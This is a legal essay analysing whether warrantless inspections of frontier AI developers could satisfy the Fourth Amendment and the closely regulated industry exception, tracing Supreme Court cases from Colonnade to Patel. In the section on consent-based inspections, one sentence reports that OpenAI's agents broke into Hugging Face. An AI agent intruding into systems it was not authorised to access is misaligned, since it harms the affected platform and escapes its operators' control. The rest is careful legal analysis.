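# Warrantless inspection of frontier AI developers and the closely regulated industry exception

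## What a warrantless inspection is and what it would mean for an AI developer

In the United States, a government inspector who wants to look around a business normally needs the owner's permission or a legal demand that a judge or another neutral official can review. In a warrantless inspection, a statute lets officials enter and examine the premises without either, and an owner who turns them away risks a penalty. American courts accept this for only a few industries, including gun dealing and mining, which they call "closely regulated" (sometimes "pervasively regulated"). The government supervises these industries so thoroughly that anyone who enters one has little reason to expect privacy from inspectors.

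Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use or by their revenue. Several of the leading proposals for regulating them depend on auditors being able to enter their facilities, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a federal approval system for frontier models. A federal or state law that let those auditors enter without a warrant from a judge would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

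### The Fourth Amendment and what counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment has two clauses (reprinted in Bomboy (2026), *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). One protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The other, the Warrant Clause, lets a judge issue a warrant only if there is probable cause, supported by a sworn statement, and the warrant specifically describes the place to search and the things to seize.

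The Fourth Amendment does not explicitly say that a search needs a warrant, but courts have drawn that rule from its text. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a search without prior approval from a judge or magistrate is "per se unreasonable", apart from a few well-defined exceptions. The government must therefore justify searching without a warrant, and a business that objects does not have to show that the inspection would harm it.

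All this applies only if there is a search. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) sets out the two tests that courts use. Officials carry out a search when they obtain information by physically intruding on a protected area, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. An inspector who walks past the reception desk into an AI laboratory meets the intrusion test. An inspector who logs in to the company's servers from a government office does not physically intrude, so a court would have to apply the privacy test instead.

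The latest guidance on that point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from Google, even though Google held the records and the police wanted only a couple of hours of them. The ruling makes it hard to argue that a brief remote look is too small to count as a search. But the case concerned one man's movements, so it does not settle how much protection a company's files keep when stored on someone else's machines.

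A regulator can learn some things about a company without conducting a search. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an inspector may look at whatever the public can see and may use whatever an employee chooses to report. A regulator can therefore read an AI developer's published safety reports and listen to a whistleblower without a warrant. But the Court refused to infer a right of entry from this, because a company that lets its employees into a room has not opened it to government agents.

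### Whose right it is

This protection covers companies as well as householders. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a warehouse owner who had refused to admit a fire inspector without a warrant. The Court saw the same danger as in a private home, that an inspector in the field would decide alone whom to search. In *Barlow's* the Court added that the American colonists' hatred of general searches came largely from merchants, whose premises and goods British customs officers could search at will, so it would be odd to read the amendment as leaving businesses out. The protection applies whether the official is looking for a crime or a breach of regulations, since the owner loses the same privacy either way. It is still weaker for businesses than for homes, and *See* left room for officials to inspect commercial premises in many more situations.

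When an inspector wants to examine a developer's AI model, the Fourth Amendment right at stake belongs to the company. No US court appears to have treated a model as having a Fourth Amendment right of its own. Alexander and Caviola (2026) write in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way. Courts have also refused to recognise AI systems as inventors or authors, though Quartz (2026) points out that they relied on the wording of the statutes and did not address the constitutional question.

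### Three lawful ways into a business

An administrative search is an inspection to check compliance with regulations, as distinct from a search for evidence of crime. Judges enforce this distinction. In 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative inspection warrant for a workplace immigration raid, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant for Worksite Immigration Enforcement*. The government could not use the easier procedure to avoid the showing that a criminal search warrant requires. AI inspectors would face the same objection if their real purpose were to gather evidence for a prosecution.

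Inspectors can enter a business with consent, through legal process, or under the closely regulated industry exception. An emergency can also justify entry.

Consent is by far the most common basis for a warrantless inspection. In *Barlow's* the Court expected the great majority of businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the Labor Department had not shown a widespread pattern of refusal. Figures from private homes suggest that this willingness depends on the consequences of refusing. Justice Clark, dissenting in *See*, reported that in Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, householders turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 calls in 1966, or about one in six. In San Francisco, where an ordinance required householders to let inspectors in, fewer than ten refused in a year.

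A company that consents can also set the terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation that followed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

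When a business does not consent, an agency ordinarily needs legal process. For documents, it can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's signature. Under *See*, the demand must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific about what it covers, and the recipient can have a court review it before facing any penalty for refusing. Lawyers call this chance to object "precompliance review", and since *Patel* it has been the minimum for an administrative search outside the exceptions. In *Patel*, the Court sketched a simple procedure in which an officer fills in a form and does not need probable cause to suspect a violation. A business that objects asks an administrative law judge or similar official to cancel the demand, and an officer who reasonably fears tampering can guard the records until the hearing. In 2002 the Justice Department counted about 335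 separate federal subpoena powers of this kind.

Inspectors generally need an administrative warrant to enter a building over the owner's objection. A judge can issue one without evidence that the business has broken a rule. Under *Barlow's*, the agency need only show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how workers are spread across industries and how often the agency wants to visit each kind of workplace. A plan to visit every developer above some threshold of computing power twice a year, or to choose developers at random, would seem to qualify. With a warrant, a neutral official confirms that the statute authorises the visit and that the agency has followed its plan, and the owner learns what the inspectors may look at and where they must stop.

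The closely regulated industry exception lets officials inspect a business without a judge's approval. By the count in *Patel*, the Supreme Court had applied it to four industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The usual justification is that an owner who chooses such a trade knows it is closely supervised and, in effect, accepts that supervision in advance.

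### What an inspector would want to see

The federal workplace safety statute at issue in *Barlow's* let inspectors examine "structures, machines, apparatus, devices, equipment, and materials" and question staff in private. At an AI developer, most of what matters in an inspection is data, much of it very valuable to competitors.

The most sensitive item is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so an inspector who took one would be taking the product itself. Training code and training records would show how the company built a model and how much computing power it used. Usage logs would show what the model did afterwards and may contain customers' conversations. Internal test results could reveal a dangerous ability that the company had found and not disclosed. *Verification methods for international AI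 agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting developers through staff interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. The paper concerns treaties between countries, but a domestic regulator would want much the same things.

Inspectors would also want to visit data centres, which hold the specialised chips (the "compute") on which companies train and run models. *Certified Safe* suggests random or routine audits of the largest ones, to catch companies that train models above a reporting threshold and understate how much computing power they used. Few sites are big enough for frontier training, so inspectors would have few to visit. An inspector can estimate the size of a data centre by looking at it, but Wasil and colleagues think that detecting an unauthorised training run would probably require chips that log their own activity.

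How deep an inspection must go depends on what the regulator is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model they could see. Extra queries helped more than seeing inside the model when the auditors measured whether it treated two groups of people differently. Access to the inner layers was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Inspectors who could only read documents would therefore miss some kinds of cheating. Companies resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and private information, so a court challenge to a broad inspection law is likely.

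### Why arrive unannounced

A regulator might want to inspect without notice because some violations are easy to hide. In *Barlow's*, the Labor Department distinguished structural defects in a factory, which nobody can quickly conceal, from the many smaller hazards that an employer with an hour's warning can fix or disguise. The Supreme Court had already conceded in *See* that surprise may "often" be crucial to routine business inspections. AI developers have both kinds of evidence. A data centre cannot be moved overnight, but an engineer can delete logs, switch on a neglected monitoring system or replace one version of a model with another in minutes.

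The government can conduct a surprise inspection with a warrant. A judge can issue one *ex parte*, after hearing only the government, so the company first learns of the inspection when the inspectors arrive. In *Patel*, the Court expressly left that option open. Congress could therefore authorize surprise inspections of AI developers without relying on the closely regulated industry exception, and a government that wants to inspect without a warrant has to give a reason other than surprise.

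### The order of questions a court would follow

If a law let inspectors enter frontier developers' offices and data centres unannounced and without a warrant, and a developer sued, a court would take up the following questions in order.

1. **Is there a statute that authorises the search?** An agency cannot give itself the power. *The Junking of the Fourth Amendment*, a comment in the Tulane Law Review, describes the exception as one that lets Congress and the states authorise warrantless inspections by statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) recognised broad power in Congress to design such inspections for the liquor trade. The wording matters as well, because a power to enter "workplaces" might not cover copying model weights from a rented server. Without a statute that reaches the search in question, the inspectors need consent or a warrant.

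2. **Is frontier AI development a closely regulated industry?** If it is not, the developer must at least have precompliance review, however serious the risks that the law addresses.

3. **Does the inspection scheme meet the *Burger* criteria?** These three conditions take their name from *New York v. Burger* (1987), the junkyard case. A substantial government interest must lie behind the regulation. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further it. And the statute must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, meaning rules that tell the owner what inspectors will search and that limit the inspectors' discretion. A scheme that misses any one of them fails, even in an industry that is closely regulated. Los Angeles lost *Patel* on this ground too: the Court held that hotels were not closely regulated, and added that the city's inspection ordinance would have failed on necessity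 and on the substitute for a warrant even if they had been.

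## How the Supreme Court built the exception: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards

The Supreme Court developed the closely regulated industry exception in a handful of cases between 1970 and 1987. In each one, a business owner challenged a search that a statute seemed to allow, and the Court had to explain why the trade differed from the warehouse in *See*. The Court first relied on the long history of liquor taxes. By 1987 it was applying a three-part test, which a New York junkyard law passed even though its inspection clause was only three years old when the police used it.

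### Liquor: no force without a statute

The U.S. Supreme Court first described the exception in *Colonnade Catering* (1970), a case the government lost. Colonnade was a New York caterer with a licence to serve alcohol and the federal tax stamp for retail liquor dealers. A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party there noticed a possible breach of the excise tax law. Agents returned during another party, inspected the cellar without the manager's consent and asked to see inside the locked liquor storeroom. The company's president refused to open it and asked if they had a warrant. They said they did not need one. When he refused again, an agent broke the lock, and they took bottles that they apparently suspected someone had illegally refilled.

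Federal statutes let Treasury officials enter a liquor dealer's premises during business hours to inspect the records and the stock. An owner who refused to admit them forfeited $500, but no statute authorized them to break in.

The government defended the search by citing early liquor laws. An English law of 1660 let commissioners enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts passed a similar law in 1692. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress taxed spirits and let federal officers inspect distilleries and importers' premises without a warrant. People who passed such laws while adopting the amendment can hardly have thought the inspections unreasonable. The Court had used similar reasoning about customs seizures in 1886. It now accepted that Congress had broad power over liquor inspections, so the warrant rule from *See* did not apply.

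But Congress had chosen to punish refusal with a fine and had not authorised force, so the agents had no right to break the lock. The vote was 5–3, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out in dissent that the $500 fine was the price of four or five cases of spirits. A dealer with a storeroom full of illegal liquor would rather pay it than open the door. The majority did not answer him, but on its reading, Congress would have to fix a penalty that was too small.

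The same would apply to an AI statute. If its only penalty for refusing an inspection were a fine, inspectors could not enter a data centre by force without a warrant, and the developer might find the fine small enough to pay.

### Guns: accepting the inspections with the licence

The first warrantless inspection that the Court upheld under this doctrine was of a pawnshop in Hobbs, New Mexico. The owner was a former police officer who had run the shop for 12 years and had a federal licence to sell sporting weapons, according to the Tenth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Biswell* (1971). On February 4, 1970, a city detective and a Treasury investigator paid him a routine visit, looked at his books and asked to see his locked gun room. When the owner asked about a warrant, the investigator had none, but handed him a copy of the inspection clause in the Gun Control Act of 1968, which let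 officials enter a dealer's premises during business hours and examine records, firearms and ammunition. The owner read it, said he guessed it was okay, and unlocked the room. Inside were two sawed-off rifles that his licence did not cover. Prosecutors won a conviction on one count, dealing in such weapons without paying a special $200 tax.

The appeals court ruled the rifles inadmissible, partly because giving way to an official who claims legal authority is not free consent. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), holding that the legality of the search did not depend on consent. A search under a valid warrant is lawful even if the householder who opens the door does not want the police there. Likewise, the statute authorized the pawnshop inspection, and that was enough for an inspection system "carefully limited in time, place, and scope".

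The Court still had to explain why a statute was enough for guns when it was not enough for warehouses. It admitted that federal control of the gun trade was less deeply rooted in history than control of liquor, so it could not simply repeat the reasoning of *Colonnade*. It relied first on the importance of gun control, since inspections help keep guns in traceable channels and away from buyers who should not have them. It also thought that requiring a warrant would make inspections less effective. Owners cannot easily hide the building-code violations at issue in *See*, but gun inspections had to be unannounced, and perhaps frequent, to deter violations.

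The Court's new reason, now the usual justification for the exception, was that the dealer had chosen to accept a federal licence knowing that inspectors would look at his records and stock. Each year the government also sent every licensed dealer updated rules describing his obligations and the limits of the inspector's authority. The Court concluded that the inspections posed only a limited threat to the dealer's reasonable expectations of privacy.

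Justice Douglas, who had written *Colonnade*, dissented. He noted that the gun clause was almost identical to the liquor clause, which had not authorised entry by force, and he regarded any search over the owner's objection as forcible, even if nobody broke a lock. The majority thought the absence of force distinguished the two cases. After *Biswell*, a general right of entry still does not allow an inspector to break a lock, but the government can make refusal a crime and inspect the premises of an owner who gives in to the threat. The choice the Court attributed to the dealer was also limited, because he could not lawfully sell guns without the licence. The argument from choice is weaker for a company that was already in business when Congress wrote the inspection rules than for someone who took a licence afterwards.

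### Workplaces: the exception cannot cover everyone

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Labor Department tried to extend this reasoning to nearly every employer in the country. It argued that all businesses in interstate commerce had long been under close federal supervision, citing the Walsh-Healey Act of 1936, which set minimum wages and maximum hours for companies with government contracts.

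The Court rejected the argument. It said that wage rules for government contractors had not prepared all of American commerce for inspection of "working conditions to the minutest detail", and that doing business across state lines could be called consent to a search only by a fiction. Few businesses have no effect on interstate commerce, so the department's version of the exception would have opened nearly every business to inspection without a warrant. The Court described the exceptions for liquor and guns as responses to "relatively unique circumstances". Those trades differed from others in their long tradition of close government supervision, which anyone entering them must already know about.

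The Court did leave room for statutes that "apply only to a single industry", where regulation might already be pervasive enough for the exception to apply. A law that let inspectors into every company that uses AI would therefore look like the one that failed in *Barlow's*. A law limited to the few companies that train frontier models would avoid that objection. It would still run into the requirement of a long tradition of regulation if the Court meant that literally, but a decision three years later showed that it did not.

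### Mines: a fixed schedule and a court order

Federal safety law first reached stone quarries in 1966. In April 1978 a federal inspector cited Waukesha Lime and Stone, a Wisconsin quarry company, for 25 alleged safety violations. When he returned in July, the company had not fixed four of them. About an hour into that visit, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let him continue without a warrant. The government sued to stop Dewey from refusing again. The trial court sided with Dewey because quarries, unlike liquor, had no long tradition of regulation.

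In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling. Eight justices voted for the government, seven of them on Justice Thurgood Marshall's reasoning that a warrant adds little if a statute gives the owner the same assurances.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 was unusually specific about inspections. Inspectors had to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. They had to visit mines that gave off explosive gases at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days. They also had to return where they had found violations, and go at once if a miner reported an imminent danger. The safety standards were all set out in the act or in published regulations, and the act barred anyone from giving a mine advance notice of an inspection. By contrast, the workplace law in *Barlow's* applied to businesses of every kind and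 had no inspection schedule or standards for choosing which to visit. An employer had little reason to expect an inspector and no way of knowing why his business had been chosen.

The U.S. Supreme Court then addressed the lack of a long history of regulation. Marshall wrote that the age of a regulatory scheme is often important, but that the deciding factor is how pervasive and regular the regulation is. Otherwise, he reasoned, a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power could never come under the exception, however carefully Congress designed the inspections.

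The act also prohibited inspectors from entering by force if an owner refused them. The government had to ask a federal court for an order against future refusals, and the owner could use the hearing to argue that the search went beyond the inspectors' authority or to ask for special protection. Marshall cited an earlier case in which inspectors had to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. An AI developer worried about its model weights would want such a hearing.

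Despite the hearing, an owner could still be penalised for refusing entry. The inspector had issued a citation when Dewey stopped him, and the company faced a $1,000 civil penalty. It argued that the act gave inspectors a right to enter but did not oblige an owner to do anything, and that a court order was the government's only remedy. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission rejected both arguments in *MSHA v. Waukesha Lime and Stone* (1981), decided 19 days after the Supreme Court ruling, and upheld the penalty, holding that the government could both seek a court order and penalise the owner. The company had demanded a warrant before the Court decided it had no right to one, and it faced the penalty without the precompliance review that protects businesses outside the exception.

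Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result in *Dewey* but not with the majority's reasoning. He wrote that Congress has regulated illegal drugs pervasively, and for longer than it has regulated mines, yet the Court would surely strike down a law allowing surprise searches of any property that might contain drugs. He voted for the government because the quarry was largely visible from outside and so had little Fourth Amendment protection. The government's lawyer had described it as two open pits, up to 30 feet deep. That reasoning would not help a regulator who wanted to see inside an AI laboratory.

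In *Barlow's*, the Court had justified the exception by saying that an owner consents to regulation when he enters the trade. Justice Stewart, the only dissenter, objected that many quarry owners had entered the trade before regulation began in 1966. He warned that Congress could now avoid the Fourth Amendment one industry at a time by calling each one dangerous, regulating it heavily and authorising warrantless inspections.

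The majority had no real answer on consent. Its test is only whether the rules are so comprehensive and clear that an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections for specific purposes, and an owner can be aware of rules he never chose. That shift from consent to awareness matters a great deal for frontier developers, which were in business before any inspection law. Stewart's warning about Congress has more force, but *Dewey* sets some limit, since the mine safety law did far more than declare mining dangerous: it set detailed standards and a fixed number of inspections. How much of that detail the Constitution required became the main dispute in the next case.

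### Junkyards: the search of Joseph Burger's yard

Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts from a fenced open lot in Brooklyn. At about noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers entered the yard. They belonged to the Auto Crimes Division of the New York City police, which inspected five to ten such businesses a day. They asked for Burger's licence and his "police book", the record that dealers had to keep of the vehicles and parts they acquired and sold. He had neither. The officers told him they would inspect the yard, and he did not object. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts and checked them on a police computer, which showed that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. They also traced a wheelchair and a walker to a stolen vehicle. Prosecutors charged him with five counts of possessing stolen property and one of running an unregistered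 dismantling business.

The officers relied on a 1973 state law that required vehicle dismantlers to register and keep records, and on an inspection clause added in 1979. The clause let any police officer or motor vehicle official ask to see a dismantler's records during business hours and examine the vehicles and parts that the records were supposed to cover. Refusing was a misdemeanour. New York's highest court held that the clause violated the Fourth Amendment because it let police look for stolen property under the guise of regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause in *New York v. Burger* (1987), with six justices in the majority.

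Justice Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall and, for most of the opinion, Justice O'Connor. Brennan had joined the majority in both *Biswell* and *Dewey*, and Marshall had written *Dewey*. They accepted the exception but objected that the Court had upheld a statute with few requirements under a test designed for detailed regulation.

### Was it a closely regulated trade?

Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, first described what the law required of dismantlers. They had to register, pay a fee, keep the police book, and display their registration number at their business, on its documents, and on vehicles and parts passing through it. Those who did not comply risked criminal penalties, fines and the loss of their licence. Nearly forty other states had laws allowing warrantless inspections of junkyards or dismantlers.

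The law's age was a difficulty, since it was only nine years old at the time of the search and its inspection clause only three. Blackmun conceded that age had "some relevancy", but replied that car junkyards could not have an ancient history of supervision because cars themselves were fairly new. Governments had taken little notice of abandoned cars until the 1950s, when the steel industry could no longer easily absorb them all. He also argued that car dismantling was "a new branch" of an old trade and shared its history of regulation. Junk shops and secondhand dealers had always salvaged the usable parts of things people threw away, as dismantlers did with cars, and New York had required junk dealers to keep records and open them to the police for at least 140 years.

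Brennan replied that the old junk laws added little, because they were about as light as the new one and *Barlow's* had required a tradition of *close* supervision. The 1973 law did not govern the condition of the premises, the method of work, the hours or the equipment. He argued that the inspection clause could not itself count as evidence of close regulation, since a law could then justify warrantless searches simply by authorizing them. That left registration and record-keeping, and New York City demanded as much or more from bowling alleys, coffeehouses, laundries, locksmiths, sightseeing guides and many others. Brennan concluded that if these rules made dismantlers closely regulated, few businesses would fall outside the category.

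Brennan's argument is stronger. Blackmun answered a similar complaint from the American Civil Liberties Union by saying that the number of pages of regulation is not decisive, and that it is enough that an owner cannot help knowing that inspections will come. But a legislature can meet that standard by passing a prominent inspection clause, which is the circularity Brennan objected to.

The majority's conclusion was also easier to reach than it looks, because hardly anyone had argued that junkyards were not closely regulated. New York's highest court had never suggested it, and Burger's own lawyers seemed to concede the point in an earlier brief. The case is therefore weaker authority for the idea that registration and record-keeping are enough to make a trade closely regulated. The "new branch" argument works only if the new trade branches from an older one that is itself closely regulated.

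### The three criteria

The U.S. Supreme Court then gathered the three conditions now known as the *Burger* criteria from its earlier cases and held that New York met them all.

**A substantial government interest.** When the governor signed the 1979 clause, he reported that thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, causing losses above $225 million, and that drivers paid insurance premiums well above the national average. The Court found the state's interest in reducing car theft plainly substantial and tied it to junkyards, the main market for stolen cars and parts. Brennan did not dispute the figures but objected that the Court had weakened the requirement, since it had described the interest in *Biswell* as "urgent". A law aimed at the risks of frontier AI could probably meet either standard, and this condition has done little to restrain legislatures.

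**Necessity.** The majority held that regulating dismantlers served the state's interest, because theft pays only if someone buys the goods. It also held that the regulation could not work without warrantless inspections, because stolen parts often pass through a junkyard quickly and inspections had to be frequent and unannounced to find them. In *Dewey* the Court had deferred to Congress's judgment, based on a Senate report, about how easily mine owners could hide hazards. In *Burger* it mostly reasoned from the nature of the trade and quoted *Biswell*. Brennan pointed out that police can get an *ex parte* warrant, and the majority did not respond.

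The majority found the statute an adequate substitute for a warrant because it told dismantlers that inspections would happen regularly, who could carry them out and what inspectors could examine. The majority also found that the statute limited inspectors' discretion enough, since they could inspect only during business hours, only businesses in one group of related trades, and only the records, vehicles and parts that the law covered. The statute did not cap the number of visits, but the Court treated this as only one factor and noted that the gun law in *Biswell* had no cap either.

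Brennan's strongest criticism concerns this last condition. The clause did not require regular inspections, so a yard might be inspected every day or never. The police had no rules for choosing among yards, and the state could not explain why they had picked Burger's. The majority acknowledged in a footnote that the reason was "unclear from the record" and that the police had apparently worked from a list compiled by detectives.

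That footnote is hard to reconcile with *Dewey*, where the Court distinguished the mine law from the workplace law partly because the owner in *Barlow's* had no idea why his business had been chosen. Burger was in the same position. The majority addressed how often inspectors could come but did not explain how the law guided their choice of whom to visit. Its best support is *Biswell*, where the Court upheld a gun law that had no selection rules. The majority followed that more permissive precedent rather than *Dewey*.

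### Police officers as inspectors

New York's highest court had struck down the clause because it thought the real purpose was to catch criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a state can attack one problem through both criminal law and regulation, even if their ultimate aim is the same. Criminal law punishes people who steal cars or keep stolen ones. Regulation sets rules for a business so that stolen cars are harder to sell, and officials have to be able to check that the business follows them. Inspectors who find evidence of a crime during a proper inspection can use it, as the Treasury investigator did in *Biswell*.

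Police could also carry out the inspections, as long as the scheme was "properly administrative". Many states could not afford a specialised agency for every scheme, and the federal agents in *Colonnade* and *Biswell* could make arrests too.

Brennan argued that the officers in this case were searching only for evidence of crime. Once Burger had said that he had no licence and no police book, they knew about every breach of the regulations that he could have committed. No regulation prohibited keeping stolen parts. A registered dealer could lose his registration over them, but Burger had none to lose. Any further search could therefore only produce evidence of a crime, and Brennan argued that this required a warrant and probable cause. The wheelchair and the walker supported his argument, since neither is a vehicle or a part of one.

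The majority replied that this would reward the worst dealers, because a dismantler could send police away by keeping no books, while one who kept proper books would have to let police check his stock against them. Brennan answered that running an unregistered yard was a felony, so the officers probably had grounds for an ordinary search warrant, and some could have waited in the yard while the others went to get it. That seems right on Burger's facts, and getting a warrant would have been little trouble. But the majority's position is easier to apply as a general rule, because inspectors do not have to work out at each step whether a regulatory penalty is still possible. O'Connor did not join this part of Brennan's dissent, though she joined the rest. The Court expressly left open whether the officers had gone too far with the wheelchair and the walker.

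If inspectors found evidence of fraud or theft at an AI developer, they could therefore probably give it to prosecutors, as long as the inspection had a real regulatory purpose. *Burger* gives much less support to an inspection that could not lead to any regulatory consequence, because the majority insisted that checking the stock of a dealer who had no records still served the aims of the regulatory scheme.

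Brennan thought the ruling would "virtually eliminate" Fourth Amendment protection for businesses facing administrative searches. *The Junking of the Fourth Amendment*, published the following year, also predicted that the exception would keep growing. Brennan noted that Burger could still challenge the search under New York's constitution, and the state's highest court later relied on that constitution to reject *Burger*.

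## What City of Los Angeles v. Patel changed

For 28 years after *Burger*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether any other industry fell within the exception. It next considered the question in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest registers, and this time the government lost.

### The ordinance

Los Angeles required every hotel and motel to record each guest's name and address, the number of people in the party, the make and licence plate of any car, the dates of the stay, the room, the rate and the method of payment. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification, and the operator had to record its number. Operators had to keep these records at or beside the reception desk for 90 days and show them to "any officer of the Los Angeles Police Department" who asked. Refusing was a misdemeanour,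 punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The ordinance required officers to avoid disrupting the business where possible, but it did not limit how often they could inspect or how they chose among hotels.

The city wanted to drive out prostitution and drug dealing, especially from motels that rented rooms by the hour for cash (Milligan 2015, *The Right “to Be Secure”*). It reasoned that criminals would avoid a hotel if the police could read its register at any time.

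A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003. Both sides agreed that police had inspected registers without consent or a warrant, and that the only issue was whether the ordinance was constitutional. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* (2015) mentions, as background, a claim that officers had used their power to harass motels owned by Indian-Americans. The trial court ruled for the city because it thought the operators had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the registers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, eventually reversed by seven votes to four. It reasoned that the registers were the hotels' private property and that an owner may keep others from reading them. The Supreme Court affirmed the Ninth Circuit by five votes to four, in an opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor.

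### Suing over the law itself

The motels had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a statute itself rather than one particular use of it. Los Angeles first argued that the Fourth Amendment rules out such challenges because the reasonableness of a search depends on its facts, and it cited a sentence from *Sibron v. New York* (1968) that nearly supported this. The majority confined *Sibron* to its circumstances. The New York law in that case, which let police stop and search people in the street, was so new and loosely worded that nobody could yet tell what it authorised. The Court said a facial challenge can go ahead where a statute is clear, and it listed several that had succeeded.

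The city also relied on *United States v. Salerno* (1987), under which a facial challenge fails unless the law is invalid in every set of circumstances. It pointed out that police could lawfully read a register in an emergency, with a warrant or with the owner's consent. The majority answered that those searches do not depend on the ordinance, so they do not count as applications of it. It took this reasoning from an abortion case. Pennsylvania had argued that its law requiring married women to notify their husbands was valid because most would do so anyway, but the Court considered only the women whom the law actually constrained.

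Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, disagreed and gave five examples of lawful uses of the ordinance. In the most telling one, police arrive with a search warrant and the operator refuses to say where the register is. California's obstruction law might not punish mere silence, but the ordinance plainly required the operator to produce the register, and the Fourth Amendment gives nobody a right to defy a warrant. Alito would have let the city keep its 116-year-old rule and had courts forbid only abusive searches, such as repeated visits to a hotel that had done nothing wrong.

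The majority replied in a footnote that a penalty attached to searches the statute does not authorise cannot save a statute that authorises unconstitutional ones. Alito's example shows that the ordinance had some lawful effect, but if that were enough to save it, a legislature could protect any warrantless search law by adding a penalty for obstructing lawful searches. His narrower remedy would also leave owners to suffer abusive searches before getting relief. Alito overstated the loss when he complained that the city could "never" enforce the rule again, because the Court left the register requirement in force and the city could still add a procedure for objecting.

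Only Justices Alito and Thomas dissented on this point. Justice Scalia, who wrote the main dissent, saw no reason to reject a challenge because it was labeled facial. In his view, a court always rules on a law's application, and how much of the law survives depends on the breadth of the court's reasoning.

An AI developer could therefore challenge an inspection statute as a whole, but it would still need standing, the right to sue. Milligan points to *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), which requires a search that has already happened or is "certainly impending". The motels met that requirement because the city admitted the inspections. A developer facing a statute that fixed two visits a year could probably meet it before the first visit. If Congress left the inspection rules to an agency to write later, a court might well treat the suit as premature, or find the law as hard to judge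 as the one in *Sibron*.

### A chance to object before the penalty

Patel's central holding is that, absent consent, an emergency or a similar exception, the government must give the subject of an administrative search an opportunity for precompliance review before a neutral decision-maker. Los Angeles offered no such review, and officers could arrest a hotel operator on the spot for refusing a search. The Court worried that officers could exceed the ordinance's limits or use it as a pretext for harassment. Even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, the operator could still be arrested for refusing the next search.

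The constitutional requirement is modest. A hearing takes place only if the owner objects, which the Court expected to be rare. The Court did not prescribe a form for the review, though an administrative subpoena would do.

The lower courts had disagreed about whether reading the motels' registers was a search, and the majority treated it as one without discussion. A demand to see a developer's training records or usage logs should therefore count as a search too, even if the law requires the developer to keep them. The Court did not rule on the duty to keep registers, because the motels had not challenged it. A statute could require developers to keep detailed logs for years, and a developer relying on *Patel* could object only to how officials got access to them.

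The majority assumed, without deciding, that the inspections had a purpose other than criminal investigation, although the motels disputed this. *Patel* therefore gives little guidance on when an inspection by police officers is truly administrative, and *Burger* is still the main authority on that question.

Little interpreted the decision as setting a clear rule for virtually all government inspection programmes. But the rule is only a default, and it does not apply where the closely regulated industry exception does. Los Angeles also claimed that exception.

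### Why hotels did not qualify

Sotomayor began by noting that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Later arguments about the exception often repeat this count. She wrote that listing the four refuted the city's argument that hotels belonged with them, because nothing inherent in running a hotel "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". As examples of such a risk, she cited the mining industry's accident record and the role of junkyards as the main market for stolen cars. In a footnote, she added that criminals can misuse practically any commercial premises, and that hotels, unlike the four industries, "are not intrinsically dangerous".

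The Court also held that the regulations on hotels were not comprehensive enough to warn owners to expect periodic inspections. Hotels needed a licence, collected taxes, posted their rates and met sanitary standards, but every business in Los Angeles needed a licence, and only a few rules, such as the one on changing the linen between guests, were particular to hotels. The Court compared the hotel rules to the minimum wage and maximum hours rules in *Barlow's*, and reasoned that if rules of that sort were enough, it would be hard to think of a business that did not qualify as closely regulated.

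She also remarked that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Brennan had complained of this kind of circularity in *Burger*, where a prominent inspection clause seemed to help justify itself. The remark is not a holding, since nobody had pressed the point, but it strongly suggests that a legislature cannot create a closely regulated industry by passing an inspection power and little else.

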